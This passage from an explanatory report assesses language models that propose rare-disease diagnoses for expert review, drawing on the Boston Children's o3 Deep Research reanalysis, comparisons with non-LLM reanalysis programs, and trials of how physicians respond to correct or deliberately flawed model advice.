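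A search can return only what someone has written down. In some people, the artery to the right side of the liver runs behind the head of the pancreas, and a surgeon who doesn't expect it there may cut it. Textbooks describe this variation and how to protect the artery. A patient's CT scan shows whether they have it, but if the radiologist did not mention it in the report, no search of the record or the literature will reveal that the patient has it.

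An agent system could call an image-analysis program to trace the vessels, much as DeepRare calls Exomiser, though it would then depend on that program's accuracy. Other facts, such as how firmly the tumour sticks to the vein behind it or how easily the tissue tears, often become clear only when the surgeon starts to separate the tumour from the vein.

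## Models as a source of candidates for expert review

None of the systems described so far meets the requirements for clinical use on its own, but a model that only proposes candidates for experts to test does not need to be as accurate. If it misses a diagnosis, the patient is no worse off, provided that doctors keep looking as they would have without it. If it proposes a wrong one, an expert spends some time rejecting it. Its usefulness therefore depends on how many candidates experts have to check for each correct diagnosis, and how reliably they reject the wrong ones.

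The largest test of this approach led to 18 diagnoses among 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, though other doctors had already made seven of those diagnoses. Physicians also identified rare diseases more accurately after reading a model's suggestions. But when researchers planted errors in the suggestions, physicians scored clearly lower than those given correct ones.

### How the Boston reanalysis worked

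Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI published the study in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used o3 Deep Research, an agent system like DeepRare that searches the scientific literature over many steps before it answers. The results therefore don't show what a zero-shot model could do.

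For each case, the team prepared a packet with no identifying details, containing phenotype terms, the patient's age and gender, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a table of DNA variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, likely effect on the protein, classification in the public database ClinVar, and how clearly the sequencing had detected it in each family member. Most packets covered the child and both parents.

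Human analysts had already done much of the filtering. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a recorded discussion with three of the researchers, Alan Beggs explains that a patient's file starts with perhaps 500,000 variants. Removing the common ones leaves up to 10,000 variants in 500 to 1,000 genes. The model had to find the variant that best explained the illness and present its evidence. It usually named two to six candidates, and sometimes none of them was right.

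At least two team members reviewed each candidate, using clinical laboratories' rules for classifying variants. The team counted a diagnosis only after experts had judged the variant harmful or probably harmful, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had told the family.

### Results on cases with known answers

The researchers first tested the method on solved cases, running each one twice. The model found the right gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases (94%) covering a variety of rare conditions, and in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases (79%). They also tested it on 15 cases with long-read sequencing, which reads longer stretches of DNA. The model identified the right gene in all 15 and both harmful variants in 12.

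These scores probably overstate the method's performance, because the team used the solved cases to improve its prompts. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI recalls that the share of correct answers rose to between 80% and 90% as the team refined the prompts. The data for a solved case are also known to contain the answer, which may not be true of an unsolved case.

Catherine Brownstein of Boston Children's says that the model got 19 of 20 solved cases right in early testing, and that the patient in the remaining case had two genetic conditions. The apparent miss was her team's, because the model had found both conditions while the team had been looking at only one.

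The model also gave a confidence score for each answer, averaging 85.6 for cases it got right both times and 42.1 for those it got wrong or could not answer. The reviewers used the scores to decide which candidates to focus on. But a hospital couldn't work out from these averages how many diagnoses it would miss by reading only the high-scoring cases, because it wouldn't know how much the two groups' scores overlap. OpenAI also cautions that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The reviewers could see the scores while judging the candidates, which may have made them more willing to accept the high-scoring ones.

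### Eighteen diagnoses, eleven of them new

The team then turned to four groups of unsolved cases. Many had already been through several analysis programs and meetings of specialists.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | Cases per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 15 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 100 |
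| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 8 |
| All cases | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 21 |
| All cases, counting only new diagnoses | 376 | 11 | 2.9% | 34 |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. Excluding the sudden deaths, which made up more than half of the total, the yield would be 16 in 176, or 9.1%. The psychosis group had only 15 patients, so its true yield could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

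Seven of the 18 patients had already received the diagnosis elsewhere, but the records the researchers used did not include it. These cases amounted to an unplanned blind test, so they are good evidence that the model can find a diagnosis. However, they are poor evidence that it adds to what doctors already know, because better sharing of records would have provided the same seven diagnoses without a model.

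Some of the findings required more than a database search. In a child with early psychosis, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 with heart, immune and developmental problems. It suggested that the child was missing the piece of the chromosome whose loss causes DiGeorge syndrome. Follow-up sequencing confirmed the deletion, which was not in the variant table. In another case, the model pointed to two genes that together explained the patient's muscle and developmental problems, although the prompt had asked for a single cause.

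One of the neuromuscular diagnoses was for a woman named Kyra, whose muscles had begun to weaken when she was nine. She learned the cause, a variant in the gene *HSPB8*, about a week before her 28th birthday.

For several patients, though, ClinVar or a similar database already listed the variant as harmful or probably harmful. A much simpler program that checks old variants against new database entries could have flagged these variants. The researchers have not published a comparison with such a program on the same 376 cases, and OpenAI itself calls for studies that compare the method with standard practice. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since its staff worked on the study and its foundation is paying for the next stage.

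### Reanalysis without a language model

Reanalyzing old DNA data tends to produce new diagnoses whatever the method, because researchers keep linking more genes to diseases. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which reanalysis solved about 10% of undiagnosed cases, typically two years after the first test. Experts had examined many of the cases in those studies less often than the Boston cases.

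Microsoft's *Talos* describes an open-source program that rechecks stored variants against two public databases and applies fixed inheritance rules. It led to 241 diagnoses in 238 of 4,735 people whose earlier tests had found nothing. That yield of about 5% is close to the 4.8% in Boston. The patients were different, so the similar yields do not show that the two methods are equally good, but a yield of 4.8% is not, on its own, a reason to use a language model.

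Boston Children's has also tested its own program on a different set of patients. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to score variants. It flagged 310 variants in 253 of 2,144 patients. After two rounds of review, 42 patients still had a candidate, and their doctors judged it a likely cause of the illness in 33. Follow-up was much slower. At publication, one of the 33 had a laboratory report of a harmful or probably harmful variant, five had reports of less certain variants, and 15 cases were still in progress. Of the rest, research teams already knew about five, five had lost touch with the hospital, and two had died.

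### How much checking each diagnosis takes

In the Boston study, experts had to read about 21 cases for each diagnosis, or 34 for each new one. Each case usually came with two to six candidates, so the model must have produced roughly 750 to 2,250 in all, of which at most about 2.4% led to a diagnosis.

The expert time per diagnosis depends on three numbers:

hours per diagnosis = (candidates per case × minutes per candidate) ÷ (60 × yield)

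The researchers did not measure how long the checking took, what it cost or how many false leads they followed. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) gives six to ten minutes per case, but that may be the time the model took to run.

Rockowitz and colleagues found that reviewers' first check took an average of five minutes per variant. At that speed, if 4.8% of cases lead to a diagnosis, reviewing two candidates per case would take 3.5 hours per diagnosis, and reviewing six would take more than 10. Two people reviewed each candidate in the Boston study, which would double the time to 7 to 21 hours per diagnosis, or 11 to 34 hours per new diagnosis.

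These are rough estimates. Reviewers may reject a weak candidate in seconds, especially if the model gave it a low score, but a good one can take much longer. In one case, the model suggested that a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* explained a patient's vitiligo, a condition in which the skin loses its colour. Brownstein didn't believe it at first, but she then found that the papers supported the idea and contacted the scientist who had first cloned the gene. The team is still working on this candidate, which has taken up expert time but is not among the 18 diagnoses.

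Even the high estimate may be acceptable for a patient who has waited 20 years. Otherwise, a geneticist has to start again from thousands of variants, and Brownstein says that a single variant can take hours of work and still be rejected. But reviewers in other programs have much less work to do.

| Program | Patients | Candidates for experts to check | Diagnoses | Candidates per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
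| o3 Deep Research | 376 | Usually 2 to 6 per case | 18 | 42 to 125 |
| o3 Deep Research, new diagnoses only | 376 | Usually 2 to 6 per case | 11 | 68 to 205 |
| Boston Children's neural network | 2,144 | 310 in total | 33 likely | 9 |
| Talos | 4,735 | About 1.3 per family in validation tests | 241 | About 26, if that rate held |

The neural network required the least time from experts. Two rounds of review and the written reports took about 43 hours, or 78 minutes per likely diagnosis. Review time was low because the network flagged nothing for 88% of patients, so it probably missed many diagnoses. In *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data*, another program searched only for known harmful variants and flagged roughly 570 of 4,411 patients. Experts solved 120 of those cases, about one in five.

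The difference would grow if hospitals repeated the search regularly, as the Boston researchers hope to do. Beggs estimates that about 2,000 families in their programme still lack a diagnosis. Talos reports only variants whose evidence has changed since the last run, which came to about one per 200 patients each month, or about 10 a month for 2,000 families. A model that named two to six candidates per family would produce 4,000 to 12,000 in each run, so it too would have to report only new ones. The two approaches could work together, with a program like Talos handling routine updates and a language model trying the remaining cases.

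### Physicians who see a model's suggestions

When a doctor has a patient's history but no DNA data, the model proposes candidate diseases instead of variants. Two Chinese studies measured how a model's list changes physicians' diagnoses.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) covers nine rare blood diseases. The team at West China Hospital in Chengdu used 158 unpublished admission records, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the seven models, listing the right disease in its top ten for 70.3% of patients.

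The team then recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels of experience, and gave each physician five cases. The physicians first made a diagnosis from the record, answered again after seeing o1's ten suggestions, and gave a third answer after reading the model's reasoning.

The study reports scores and significance tests, but not the percentages of correct diagnoses before and after physicians saw the list. The two less experienced groups improved significantly after seeing the list, while the two groups of blood specialists did not. The less experienced physicians had scored below the specialists before seeing it. Afterwards the difference was no longer significant, though groups of seven are too small to show that it had disappeared. The model's reasoning added no significant benefit beyond the list.

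The Chengdu results also suggest a limit on how much a list can help. The models and the admitting doctors tended to do well on the same patients, with a correlation of 0.57, and often struggled with the same ones. All seven models did poorly on four of the nine diseases, whose records contained fewer telling details. A model adds most when it does well on patients whom doctors diagnose poorly, which happened in some cases.

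The second study involved orthopaedic surgeons, but it tested diagnosis, not surgical planning. For *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote one short case for each of 40 rare diseases that affect bones, joints or movement. Forty-two physicians diagnosed all 40 cases, then read Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions and diagnosed the cases again on the same day.

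| | Alone | After reading Claude's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mid-level physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | |

Every physician improved, by 17.5 to 35 points. No group repeated the cases without the model, so some of the gain may come from seeing them twice. The physicians could not look anything up in either round, so the gain is relative to working from memory, whereas a doctor who suspected a rare disease would normally consult a reference. The cases came from standard descriptions of each disease, which helps explain the model's high score.

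Physicians often rejected correct suggestions. After reading Claude's suggestions, they still gave a wrong diagnosis 437 times. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, where the 42 physicians could have given at most 168 wrong answers. So in the other 36 cases, physicians gave a wrong answer at least 269 times (about 18% of attempts) even though Claude's main diagnosis was correct. Strict marking may explain some of these, since a diagnosis that was too broad counted as wrong.

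### When the suggestions are wrong

Neither study is a good test of the effect of wrong suggestions. In the orthopaedic study, none of the 1,680 pairs of answers went from right to wrong, but most physicians had already misdiagnosed the four cases that Claude got wrong, so its wrong suggestions could have changed few right answers.

In the blood disease study, the odds that a physician would fail to improve were about 46 times higher when the right disease was missing from the model's list. This estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 6 to more than 5,800. It also groups physicians whose answers got worse with those whose answers stayed the same, and a list without the right disease was unlikely to help anyone improve. Physicians rated these lists as less useful, but they gave the ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they could have spotted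 the problem in time.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested the problem directly, though not on rare diseases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to judge a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's advice along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

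| | Correct advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the reasoning score was 14 points, despite the course the physicians had taken. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did not lower scores on the three cases without them, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

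The trial had no group that worked without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Errors in half of the cases are a plausible test for ultra-rare diseases, where even DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first suggestion was wrong more than half the time.

Warnings about a model's accuracy can help physicians who use its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

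Such a light works only if the other models detect the error. Planted mistakes are probably easier to catch than the ones models make naturally, because there is no reason to expect the other models to share them. If all three were as weak on a rare disease as ChatGPT was, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

The Boston researchers had a stronger safeguard, because nobody acted on a candidate until experts had classified the variant and a laboratory had confirmed it. A laboratory can show that a variant is present, but whether it explains the illness still depends partly on how experts interpret the evidence, and these experts had read the model's argument first.

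### Advice on complex operations

No published trial appears to have tested how a model's advice changes surgeons' plans for complex operations, or what surgeons do when the advice is wrong. Tseng and Wang asked neurosurgeons whether a recommendation had influenced their choice, but did not compare their plans before and after they saw it, or deliberately include wrong recommendations.

Using a model to suggest candidates is also riskier in surgery, because no laboratory test can check a plan. The main check is the judgment of the surgeon and the tumour board, which wrong advice may already have influenced. A busy surgeon might also stop looking for a better option once a reasonable plan is on the screen, which would make the model's omissions more harmful.

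Researchers could adapt the Pakistani design without putting patients at risk by giving surgeons the records and scans of past patients. They could plant a dangerous step in some of the model's plans, such as cutting through the pancreas before checking for spread, and count how many surgeons accept it. A third group working without a model would show whether the advice does more good than harm.
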